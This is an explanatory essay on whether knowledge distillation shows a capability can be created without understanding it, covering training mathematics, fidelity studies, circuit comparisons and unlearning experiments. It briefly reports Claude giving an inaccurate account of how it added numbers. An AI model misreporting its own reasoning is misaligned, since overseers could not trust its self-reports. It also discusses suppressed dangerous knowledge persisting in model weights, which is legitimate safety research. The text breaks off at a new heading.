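# Does distillation show that a capability can be created without understanding it?

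## What is distillation, and what is it said to prove?

Distillation is a machine learning method in which engineers train one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. These outputs may be labels, sets of probabilities or pieces of text. Engineers mostly use distillation to save money. When a large network does a job well but costs too much to run for millions of users, they train a smaller one to give the same answers and use it instead.

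Distillation passes a capability from teacher to student, although nobody has figured out how the teacher works internally. Some people conclude that people can create a capability without understanding how it works. Others answer that somebody had to make the teacher first, so distillation shows how to copy a capability but leaves open how to create one.

### Weights and gradient descent

A neural network turns numbers that describe an input, such as a slice of recorded sound, into numbers that represent an answer. Units arranged in layers multiply the numbers they receive, add them up and pass the results on. The weights are the multipliers on the connections between units. IBM's *What is knowledge distillation?* describes them as amplifying or diminishing the influence of one part of the network on another. The same network gives different outputs with different weights.

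Nobody types the weights in. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one and computes a single number, the loss, which grows with the size of the mistake. For every weight it then works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, and it moves the weight a small step the other way:

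new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Take a network with a single weight that multiplies its input. The input is 2, the desired output is 6 and the weight starts at 1, so the output is 2. Using squared error as the loss, the loss is 16 and its slope with respect to the weight is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the first step moves the weight to 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. The next step moves the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3. The procedure approaches the right weight by following the slope, without ever dividing 6 by 2. Networks in practical use are trained the same way, with millions or billions of weights adjusted at once. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that because researchers do not design the networks, they typically do not know how a network performs a given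 task.

### Capability and encoding

A capability is something a system can reliably do, judged by its behavior on tasks. An encoding is the way a network's weights and internal activity produce that capability. Two systems can have the same capability but quite different encodings.

Researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside their language model, Claude, as it added 36 and 59. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one path computed a rough value for the sum while another determined the last digit, and that the two combined to give 95. A schoolchild who carries the 1 also gets 95, so someone who saw only the answers could not tell the two methods apart.

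A person understands an encoding when they can explain it well enough to predict it, change it or rebuild it. Saying that a network multiplies matrices does not explain its behavior, because the same is true of every network of its kind. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this mistake the "Re-description Fallacy". A mechanistic explanation rests on interventions, in which researchers alter one part of the supposed mechanism and check what changes. The Anthropic team did this with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal pattern for Texas with the pattern for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

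Results like this one show that people can understand small pieces of an encoding. Anthropic said its method took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words, and even then the method captured only a fraction of the computation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls interpreting networks with billions of parameters (here, weights) an unsolved problem, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the people who build the leading models admit they do not fully understand them.

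Engineers do understand a good deal about the recipe for training a network. In a footnote to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that engineers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but have a poor understanding of the mechanisms that emerge from them. The dispute over distillation is about these mechanisms. Neither side holds that someone could train a network without knowing the recipe.

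### Where the method came from

In the early 2000s, the most accurate systems were often ensembles, which pooled the predictions of hundreds or thousands of separately trained models. Ensembles of that size were too large for devices such as hearing aids. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) presented a way to compress an ensemble into one small, fast model. Their small networks had a thousandth as many parameters as the ensembles and were often just as accurate. Ba and Caruana (2013) later described the procedure in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* Unlabeled data is passed through the large system, and the small network is trained on the resulting scores instead of the original labels.

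The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. They trained students on soft targets, which are the teacher's full set of probabilities over the possible answers rather than only its best one. They suggested that few people had pursued the idea because researchers tended to identify what a network has learned with the values of its weights, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could move to a network of a different shape. Instead, they proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which can be transferred to a network with different weights.

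The researchers' everyday case was speech recognition on Android phones. They started with a slightly outdated version of the network behind Android's voice search, which had about 85 million parameters and assigned each short slice of sound to one of 14,000 categories. One such network classified 58.9% of the test slices correctly. The researchers trained ten, identical except for their random starting weights, and averaged their predictions, which raised the figure to 61.1%. Running ten networks for every spoken query takes a lot of computation, so they used the ten together as a teacher to train one student of the ordinary size, without having to find out how any of the ten told one sound from another. The student classified 60.8% of the slices correctly. The share of words transcribed wrongly, which is what users notice, fell only slightly, from 10.9% for the single network to 10.7% for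 both the ten together and the student.

This student learned from the correct labels as well as from the teacher, so not all of its skill came from imitation. Ba and Caruana describe a procedure that trains the student without the original labels, which makes it a clearer example of learning by imitation.

Some researchers use the word "distillation" more broadly. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) uses it to mean replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it, and his formal definition gives the distilling algorithm complete access to the original model, including its weights. One of his algorithms uses a network's internal activity to extract an explicit decision tree. This kind of distillation uses the teacher's encoding directly, so it cannot be an example of distilling without that encoding. The dispute is about the narrower kind,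 in which the student has access to the teacher's outputs but not its internals.

### The argument from distillation

The argument is directed against a view that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, expressed in his parable *Artificial Addition* (2007). He imagines people who can add but have no idea how they do it. Their calculators are tables of sums that experts typed in, and "two hundred plus two hundred" produces an error. Onlookers propose various solutions, one of which is to train neural networks to do arithmetic without the calculator makers ever understanding how. Yudkowsky presents all these proposals as evasions, because he sees no substitute for the insight into arithmetic that the makers lack.

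In *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of a later Yudkowsky essay, a commenter objected to the demand for true understanding, writing "You can build things you don't understand" and citing machine learning as proof. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a post by an admirer of the parable, concedes that it aged badly because large language models trained on huge amounts of internet text turned out to work.

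Distillation appears to offer a tidier proof than machine learning at large, because one can list what went into the student. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

- A1. Distillation gives a student a capability that it lacked before.
- A2. The teacher's outputs go into the student's training, and nothing about the teacher's encoding does.
- A3. No engineer understands the encoding of the capability, in the teacher or in the student.
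- A4. To give a capability to a system that lacked it is to create a capability.
- A5. Therefore engineers can create a capability without an understood encoding.

The conclusion is only that understanding is unnecessary, so one genuine case would establish it. A2 also partly protects the argument from progress in interpreting networks. If a laboratory one day fully explained a teacher's encoding, A3 would be false of that teacher. But if the engineers didn't use the explanation in training, they could still say that it played no part in creating the capability.

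Hinton, Vinyals and Dean did not draw this conclusion, but their talk *Dark knowledge* contains the idea behind A2. In the slides, they tell their audience to set aside the separate networks and their weights and to "focus on the function" that the ensemble computes.

### The reply from the teacher

The same slides supply the other side with its best line. After praising what soft targets do for a student, Hinton and colleagues add: "But you have to get the soft targets from somewhere." Ba and Caruana had run into the same constraint. A small network could hold the more accurate function, yet the learning algorithms they had could not find it from the original data, so they had to train the complex model first and imitate it afterwards. In steps, the reply runs:

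- R1. Distillation needs a teacher that already has the capability.
- R2. A student gets from its teacher no capability that the teacher lacked.
- R3. The first teacher in any chain of copies got the capability from optimization, and not by imitating another system that had it.
- R4. To pass on a capability that already exists is to copy it; to create one is to bring about a capability that did not exist.
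- R5. Therefore distillation shows copying and not creation.

In R3, optimization means any process that repeatedly changes a system in ways that improve its score, such as gradient descent or natural selection. Gradient descent also trains the student, so R3 must distinguish the first teacher from the student by how they are scored, not by whether they were optimized. The first teacher is scored on success at the task itself, while the student is scored on how well its outputs agree with another system's.

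Yudkowsky's parable contained a version of this worry. He compared the calculators to tape recorders, which play back knowledge from outside but cannot generate any. A distilled network does much more than a tape recorder, since the voice-search student scored 60.8% on test recordings without a stored list of its teacher's answers to them. But R5 does not depend on the comparison, because a network that handles new inputs can still be a copy.

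R1 to R5 do not imply that anybody must understand an encoding. The reply is an objection to using distillation as evidence, so someone can accept all of it and still believe A5, on the grounds that the engineers who trained the first teacher did not understand its encoding either. Whether A5 is true depends on how first teachers come about.

### Who would have to understand?

Whether a capability is understood depends on who is supposed to understand it, and there are four candidates. The most obvious is the engineer, meaning the person or team that chooses the architecture, the data and the training algorithm.

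The training process is a less obvious candidate. Gradient descent uses every weight, and the slope for each one amounts to a prediction of how a tiny change in it would affect the loss. But the prediction holds only close to the current weights and doesn't explain what the weight is for. In the one-weight example, the slope of −16 gave the direction of the next step but not the 3.

Claude's addition suggests that a teacher may not understand its own encoding, even though the encoding is inside it. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which was not the method they had found inside it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately. This is a single small task, but it shows that a system can have a capability and give a wrong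 account of it.

The student never has access to the teacher's encoding and forms its own. The student and teacher can even have different shapes. Ba and Caruana trained networks with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) to imitate ensembles of much deeper networks, and the weights of two such systems cannot be matched one to one.

The dispute is about what engineers understand, so "nobody understands the encoding" means that no engineer does, unless the text names someone or something else. Even if teacher models understood themselves perfectly, that would not affect A5, which is about what people have to know before they can make something.

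### Three meanings of "creating a capability"

A4 and R4 define creation differently, and there is a third sense that neither of them mentions.

Creating a capability may mean giving it to a system that lacked it. The voice-search student started with random weights and learned to classify speech sounds. In this sense, its engineers created a capability, and A4 is true more or less by definition.

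To "create" a capability may mean to bring it into the world for the first time. By this standard the student created nothing, because the ten teacher networks could already do the job. R4 depends on this meaning. But people recognized speech long before any network did, so if human abilities count as existing capabilities, the teachers created nothing either. To credit the teachers with creation, a defender of R4 has to narrow the standard to something like "new to machines" and justify that restriction.

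Creating a capability may also mean going beyond every existing system. The student's accuracy was 60.8%, higher than the 58.9% of a single network of the same size trained in the ordinary way, but lower than the ensemble's 61.1%. It therefore counts as an advance only if the comparison is limited to networks of equal size.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what "creating" means. If it means giving, A4 is true and R4 is false; if it means bringing into the world for the first time, the reverse is true. The other premises do not depend on the definition. It is a question of fact whether a student can end up with something its teacher lacked (R2) and whether every first teacher came from optimization (R3).

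## How does a student network learn from outputs alone?

According to Premise A2 of the argument from distillation, the student's training uses the teacher's outputs but not its encoding. One can check this by following a single training step and noting which quantities the calculation uses. The simplest case is a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of several categories.

### From scores to soft targets

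The training program starts by running an input, such as a photograph, through the teacher. The teacher's last layer produces one number for each category, which researchers call a score or logit. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

Here vᵢ is the teacher's score for category i, pᵢ is the resulting probability, and exp is the exponential function. The sum in the denominator runs over all the categories, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a positive number that the engineers choose, and it is 1 in ordinary use. A higher T shrinks the differences between the scores, which makes the probabilities more even, or "softer". The same formula, at the same temperature, converts the student's scores, zᵢ, into its probabilities, qᵢ.

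Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the teacher's scores are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −2 for truck.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.001 |
| Probability at T = 4 | 0.562 | 0.341 | 0.098 |

The order is the same at both temperatures. But the probability for truck is so small at T = 1 that it has almost no effect, while at T = 4 it is large enough to affect training.

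The small probabilities are worth keeping because they show how the teacher generalizes. Under the plain label "cat", dog and truck are equally wrong, but this teacher gives dog about 150 times the probability of truck. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* gives the example of two handwritten 2s. A teacher might give the first a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give the second the reverse. Those numbers show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, and a higher temperature lets the student learn from them.

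### The loss and its gradient

The program next measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, where log is the natural logarithm:

C = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

It is large when the student gives a low probability to something that the teacher considers likely. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split it into two parts:

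C = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities. It measures how spread out they are and does not depend on the student. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore means lowering the divergence. If an untrained student gives each of the three categories a probability of one third, its loss at T = 4 is 1.099. Of this, 0.918 is the teacher's entropy and 0.181 is the divergence, which training can remove.

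Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss. For each of the student's scores it is

∂C/∂zᵢ = (1/T)(qᵢ − pᵢ)

The left side stands for how fast the loss rises as the student's score for category i goes up. For the untrained student at T = 4, the three slopes are:

- cat: (0.333 − 0.562)/4 = −0.057
- dog: (0.333 − 0.341)/4 = −0.002
- truck: (0.333 − 0.098)/4 = +0.059

Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its slope, so it raises the cat score, raises the dog score very slightly and lowers the truck score. With only the label "cat" at T = 1, the slopes would be −0.667, +0.333 and +0.333, and training would lower the dog and truck scores by the same amount.

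The program cannot set the scores directly, because they come from the student's weights. For each weight, it works out how much a small change would move each score, multiplies each of those amounts by the slope given above for that score, and adds the results. The only quantity in this calculation that comes from the teacher is pᵢ, so it uses none of the teacher's weights. If a person had typed in 0.562, 0.341 and 0.098, the student would have changed in the same way.

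The probabilities do not even determine the teacher's scores. Scores of 7, 5 and 0 give the same probabilities as 5, 3 and −2, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them.

The program repeats this step over many inputs, and after training the student runs at T = 1. If the engineers also have correct labels, they can add a second cross-entropy term that compares the student with the labels at T = 1. The slopes from the soft targets shrink roughly as 1/T², because they contain a factor of 1/T and softening also brings q and p closer together. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean therefore multiply the soft-target term by T², so they can change the temperature without upsetting the balance between the two terms.

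The best temperature depends on the student. At a very high temperature T, and with scores that average zero, the slope becomes approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²), where zᵢ is the student's score, vᵢ is the teacher's, and N is the number of categories. Training then matches the student's scores to the teacher's, as Caruana and his collaborators had done earlier. At lower temperatures, the very negative scores have little influence. In experiments with handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, which suggests that a very small student benefits from ignoring some of the information in the teacher's scores.

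### Two experiments from 2015

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean tested how much a student can learn from soft targets by withholding data from it. For the first test, they trained a teacher on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, shifted at random by up to two pixels. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each and made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft targets at T = 20. The student's training images were not shifted, so it had learned from the soft targets some of what the teacher had learned from shifted images.

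The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3, so it still recognized about 87% of the 3s. Most of its mistakes happened because its bias for 3, a constant the network adds to that category's score whatever the input, was much too low. When the researchers raised the bias by 3.5, the student got 98.6% of the 3s right.

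The student could learn about 3s because the teacher gave each 2, 5 or 8 some probability of being a 3. The headline figure depends on a correction of 3.5, which the researchers chose because it gave the best results on the test images, including 3s. But one constant applied to every image cannot describe the shape of a digit, so the student must have learned the shape from the teacher's probabilities. Another student, trained only on 7s and 8s, got 47.3% of the test images wrong, and a similar correction cut that to 13.2%.

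The second test used the voice-search network and about 20 million slices of sound, 3% of the usual training data. With ordinary labels, the network reached 67.3% accuracy on the slices it trained on but only 44.5% on new ones. It had largely memorized its examples, and the researchers had to stop training early because its accuracy on new speech began to fall sharply. An identical network trained with soft targets reached 57.0% on new speech and didn't need early stopping. Training with ordinary labels on all the data had given 58.9% on new speech.

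Soft targets closed nearly seven eighths of the performance gap between training on the small dataset and training on the full one. The other 97% of the recordings still influenced the student, because the teacher had trained on all of them and the student learned their patterns from the teacher's probabilities.

### Training on the teacher's text

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It is in effect a classifier whose categories are tokens, and the distillation loss applies at every position.

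Engineers can also train a student without the teacher's probabilities. In sequence-level distillation, which Song and Zheng trace to work by Kim and Rush in 2016, the teacher generates a complete response and the student trains to predict each of its tokens. Each token works like a hard label, but over many responses the labels average out to the teacher's probabilities. A teacher that gives "cat" 0.88 and "dog" 0.12 will generate "cat" in about 88 of 100 samples, so the average slope over those samples is about the same as the soft target would have given. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, also states that training on sampled text has the same objective as training on the full probabilities. Training on sampled text does take more samples.

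The teacher's outputs may include its written reasoning. Thinking Machines started with Qwen3-8B-Base, a model that had not yet gone through post-training (the last stage of training, which teaches behavior such as following instructions). The company trained this student on a larger model's responses to 400,000 prompts. The larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote out its reasoning before each answer. The student then scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

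A teacher model's written reasoning is part of its output and doesn't directly show its internal computation. Claude, for example, gave a wrong account of how it added 36 and 59. Such text can still be good training material, because the student only needs steps that lead to the right answer, even if the teacher didn't compute the answer that way.

### When the student writes and the teacher scores

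A student trained on the teacher's text learns to continue text that the teacher began, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, the text no longer resembles anything in its training, and more mistakes follow. Song and Zheng cite an older result about learners that imitate an expert. If a learner errs at a small rate ε in the situations that the expert meets, its total error over n steps can in the worst case grow in proportion to εn², because it makes about εn slips and each can spoil up to n later steps.

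On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate the text. "On-policy" means that the training examples come from the model in training. One round goes as follows:

1. The student generates a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that response and returns the probability it would have given to each token.
3. For each token, the program subtracts the log of the teacher's probability from the log of the student's.
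4. The program lowers the student's probability for tokens where the difference is positive and raises it where the difference is negative.

In the cat photograph example at T = 1, a student might give each answer a probability of one third. If it produces "truck", the difference is about 6.0, a heavy penalty. The difference is 1.0 for "dog" and −1.0 for "cat", which counts as a reward. The average over the student's own choices is about 2.0. This is the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p), in which the student and the teacher have swapped places. The forward divergence is only 0.7 because it weights each answer by the teacher's probability, so "truck" hardly counts. The reverse divergence weights each answer by the student's probability, so the penalty for "truck" gets a weight of one third. When a student is too small to match its teacher exactly, the forward divergence tends to make it spread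 its probability over all the answers the teacher might give, while the reverse tends to make it concentrate on one of the teacher's likely answers.

Thinking Machines illustrates this scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student's response used only arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the phrases that led to the error. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text. The teacher's probabilities measure how closely the student agrees with the teacher at each point, not whether the answer is correct.

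The code that Thinking Machines describes uses the teacher only to get these log probabilities and does not compute gradients through the teacher's network. Trained this way, the student that had scored 60% on AIME'24 reached 70% after about 150 training steps on about 77,000 prompts. The company extrapolated from a trend to estimate that reaching 70% by training on the teacher's text alone would take about 2 million prompts, but nobody ran that experiment.

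On-policy distillation works poorly if the student never produces responses good enough to reinforce, so engineers usually train it on the teacher's text first. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this order for six of Alibaba's smaller models. In the first phase, the students trained on teacher responses written both with and without explicit reasoning. In the second, they generated their own responses and learned to match the scores of one of two larger Qwen3 models. Both phases together took a tenth of the computing time that the four-stage training used for the larger models would have needed.

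By 2026, developers also used the method to combine several models into one. They first train a specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, mostly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward. A single student then generates responses, and the specialist for each prompt's field scores them. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) lists several recent frontier models trained this way. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation.

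Two other developers relied entirely on the teachers at this stage. *Motif 3* (2026) describes training a student from seven specialists with the automatic grading of answers switched off, so the student received no reward for correctness. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists and a loss that measures only the student's divergence from them. These are purer cases of imitation than the voice-search student, which also learned from correct labels. But each student was already a capable language model when this stage began, so imitating the specialists accounts only for what the stage added.

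### What each form reveals about the teacher

The forms of distillation differ in how much of the teacher's behavior they expose.

| What the teacher returns | What the student can learn from it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bare answer | Which option the teacher produced | The label "cat" |
| Reasoning and an answer | One complete route to an answer | Text from QwQ-32B |
| The probability of the student's token | How likely the teacher was to choose that token | *Motif 3* |
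| Probabilities for a few candidate tokens | The teacher's preferences among those candidates | *Beyond Passive Imitation*, with 16 candidates |
| Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | The teacher's preferences among all possible next tokens | *DeepSeek-V4* and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* |

In the voice-search network, a label that picks one of the 14,000 categories carries at most about 14 bits of information, whereas a soft target consists of 14,000 numbers.

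The most common form of on-policy distillation scores only the student's own token, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). This gives the correct reverse divergence on average, but a single score contains no information about the alternatives. If the untrained student answers "truck", the penalty lowers the probability of "truck" and raises the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" by equal amounts, although the teacher strongly prefers "cat". As Song and Zheng point out, the method does little to directly reinforce an answer that the teacher favors but the student almost never gives. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) scores the student's 16 most likely tokens, which adds comparisons among them but still misses any token the student ranks lower.

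DeepSeek's engineers chose the full set of probabilities because they thought single-token scores were too noisy and often made training unstable. But more information does not always help. *MOPD* (2026) found that single-token scores and scores for several candidates worked about equally well when the teachers came from the same original model as the student. When the researchers switched to a stronger mathematics teacher with a different distribution of outputs, training became unstable under both methods, and the version with more candidates collapsed around step 18.

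Song and Zheng use the term "white-box access" for methods that can use the teacher's scores for the whole vocabulary. These scores are still outputs, though the term might suggest access to the network's internals. They describe what the teacher would do next in one context, not how it computes this.

Some recent recipes use the teacher's weights in another way. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) starts the student from a merger of several fine-tuned models' weights, because this brings its outputs closer to the teachers' before distillation begins. When the merged models are also the teachers, A2 is false because part of each teacher's encoding goes directly into the student. The engineers still do not have to understand that encoding, since merging can be as simple as averaging the models' weights. But such a student is not evidence that outputs alone are enough. That evidence has to come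 from a student that started from random weights, like the voice-search network.

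## Does the copy work without anyone knowing the teacher's encoding?

Engineers can distill a network without looking inside the teacher, because the training program uses only its outputs. But the student may still acquire the teacher's encoding, just as someone can copy a letter in a language they can't read and preserve its message. So there are two claims to test: that nobody has to read the teacher's encoding, and that the student does not acquire it.

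Ordinary distillation works without anyone knowing the teacher's encoding, as the voice-search student of 2015 shows. Researchers can still use the encoding when they know it. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) describes transferring a known mechanism for tracking entities in a text from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 1 billion. Under the conditions of one theorem, knowing the encoding also makes copying more efficient. It is harder to determine whether the student acquires the teacher's encoding even when nobody knows it, and researchers have tested this in several ways.

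### How often students agree with their teachers

If training on a teacher's outputs copied the teacher completely, the student would agree with it on every input, including those the teacher gets wrong. Researchers call this agreement fidelity. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured it in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, using students that had no access to the correct labels. Many of these students had the same architecture as their teachers, so a perfect match was possible in principle.

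The researchers almost got an exact copy with a small network for handwritten digits. The teacher had trained on only 200 images and was right about 85% of the time. After training on the teacher's outputs for a very large set of handwritten characters, the student agreed with it on over 99% of test images, so it must have copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes. With a 56-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added synthetic images to the training data. When the teacher was an ensemble of five such networks, the best agreement was 86%.

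Those figures make distillation look more effective than it is, because two networks can agree by both being right. A network with 75% accuracy and one with 95% must agree on at least 70% of the test images, even if neither has learned from the other. Stanton and his colleagues therefore trained other students to imitate a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

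The researchers ruled out a lack of capacity in the student and found that more data helped only a little. The main problem was gradient descent. A 20-layer student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Agreement stayed low when the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, but it jumped to nearly 100% at 37.5%, which shows that a faithful copy existed and training from random weights did not find it.

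Later studies also found low fidelity. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students never agreed with their teachers 100% of the time, although on small datasets the students that gained most from distillation also tended to agree more with their teachers. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

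*Knowledge Distillation: The Functional Perspective*, a 2024 workshop paper, compared students with four kinds of control and found that the students resembled their teachers in two of three architectures. It also used random noise as a teacher. The results suggested that the teacher's knowledge does not adequately explain the gain in accuracy, and the paper concludes that distillation is mainly a regularizer, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

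If that were true of all distillation, it would threaten premise A1, that distillation gives the student a capability it lacked. Random noise contains no information about which photograph shows what, so students trained on noise must have learned the task from correct labels. But Stanton's students had no correct labels and still learned to classify photographs, with accuracy close to their teacher's, so A1 is safe in cases like these. Their low fidelity shows that the student acquires the capability without becoming a replica of the teacher.

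### What students inherit without being shown it

A student can still resemble its teacher in ways that its training never tested. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a teacher on photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast and color. The teacher gave the same answer to a photograph and its recolored version 92.5% of the time. A student that learned only from labels on ordinary photographs did so 71.3% of the time. A student that also matched the teacher's soft targets reached 82.1%, about halfway to the teacher, although its training included no recolored photographs. When the researchers used a teacher without the color training, the student's score dropped considerably.

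The researchers found a weaker effect with adversarial images, which are photographs altered slightly to make a network err. They computed the alterations from the teacher's weights. Of the images that fooled the teacher, 44.2% also fooled an independent student, while 48% to 52% fooled distilled students. In another pair of networks, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled the distilled and independent students about equally, so distillation had not simply made the student easier to fool. The effect disappeared when the teacher was a transformer (the architecture behind language models) and the student was a convolutional network, which processes images differently.

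Ojha and his colleagues suggest that a teacher's probabilities show how close each image lies to the boundary between categories. A student that matches them over many images learns a similar boundary and inherits the weaknesses that go with it. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns the networks' outputs for each input, and two networks can produce the same boundary with quite different weights.

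A student can match its teacher's answers while relying on different evidence. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues built images containing up to three clues to the correct label: a photograph, a picture of a clothing item, and a patch of random pixels whose position gave the label away. A teacher that has learned to use the patch but not the clothing can correctly label images containing both, and a student trained on those labels can learn to use the clothing. The researchers observed this, but also found that students trained in the standard way mostly learned the simplest clue available.

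Wu and her colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the input features that a network's answer depends on, not the computation inside it. Their result is still relevant to the encoding, because there can be several ways to produce the teacher's outputs on a set of images, and the student may learn one that the teacher doesn't use.

### Comparing the circuits

Other researchers have compared the two networks' circuits, which are the sets of components that carry out particular tasks. In a language model, many of these components are attention heads, which move information from one token to another.

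Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared how GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, and its 6-layer student DistilGPT-2 continue a series such as 1, 2, 3, 4 with other words mixed in. In the teacher, one head detected the numbers, another moved them to the end of the text, and a third attended to the last number so that the model could compute the next. The student had a counterpart to each of these heads, but not to a head that detected repeated elements. One of its processing blocks did work that the teacher spread over two. The student was also less able to compensate for losing a component. Disabling the third head reduced the teacher's score by 35% and the student's by 78%.

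Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, tested the same two models on two other tasks. The first was to identify who receives something, such as by completing "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. The second was to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. GPT-2 did this 94.0% of the time and DistilGPT-2 87.3%. An attention head in the teacher's layer 9 had a near-duplicate in the student's layer 4, with a correlation of 0.945 between their attention patterns.

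A simpler explanation than an encoding passing through outputs is that the head may have been copied along with GPT-2's weights. DistilGPT-2's makers filled its six layers with every other layer of GPT-2 instead of starting from random weights. The numbering of the heads supports this explanation. Each layer has 12 heads, and in all three pairs that Haskins and Adams matched, the student's head has the same number within its layer as the teacher's: 4, 11 and 1. If the student had started from random weights, all three numbers would match by chance about once in 1,700 tries.

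These comparisons are therefore better evidence of loss than of transfer. The student merged some functions, dropped others and failed at one task entirely, even though it began with half of its teacher's layers.

### Suppressed knowledge stays behind

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used students that started from random weights to study knowledge that stays in a model's weights but does not appear in its outputs. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" something dangerous. The usual methods keep the knowledge out of the model's outputs, but a little further training brings it back, so it must still have been in the weights in some form.

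The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages. One student started with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. Both came to match their teacher almost perfectly, so the three models would have been hard to distinguish by their outputs alone.

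Next, the researchers trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, trying several learning rates (step sizes) and judging each model by its fastest relearning. The student that started as the bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly. The student that started with random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Models with nearly identical outputs can evidently have encodings that differ in important ways.

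The teacher in that experiment had no hidden Korean ability, but the researchers also tested teachers that did. They applied three unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled each suppressed model into a network with random weights. The distillation data included Korean text, but the teachers' outputs on it showed little Korean skill. The students retained the English ability and relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model that had never been trained on Korean.

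The result depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In arithmetic, the best method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The worst method left the teacher with 62% and 6.8%. Distilling that teacher still helped, but it gave less protection.

Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights, by shrinking them and adding random noise, and then repairing the model by distillation. The more they damaged the weights, the more slowly the repaired model relearned the unwanted skill, and the more training the repair took. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. In a more realistic test, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and knowledge relevant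 to biological and cyber weapons, the method again slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average.

Slow relearning is good evidence that the suppressed knowledge was in the teacher's weights and that training on the teacher's outputs did not transfer it to the student's new weights, though some of it may have transferred. A1 should therefore be narrowed: a student acquires the capabilities its teacher displays, which may not be all that the teacher has.

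### A preference for cats in lists of numbers

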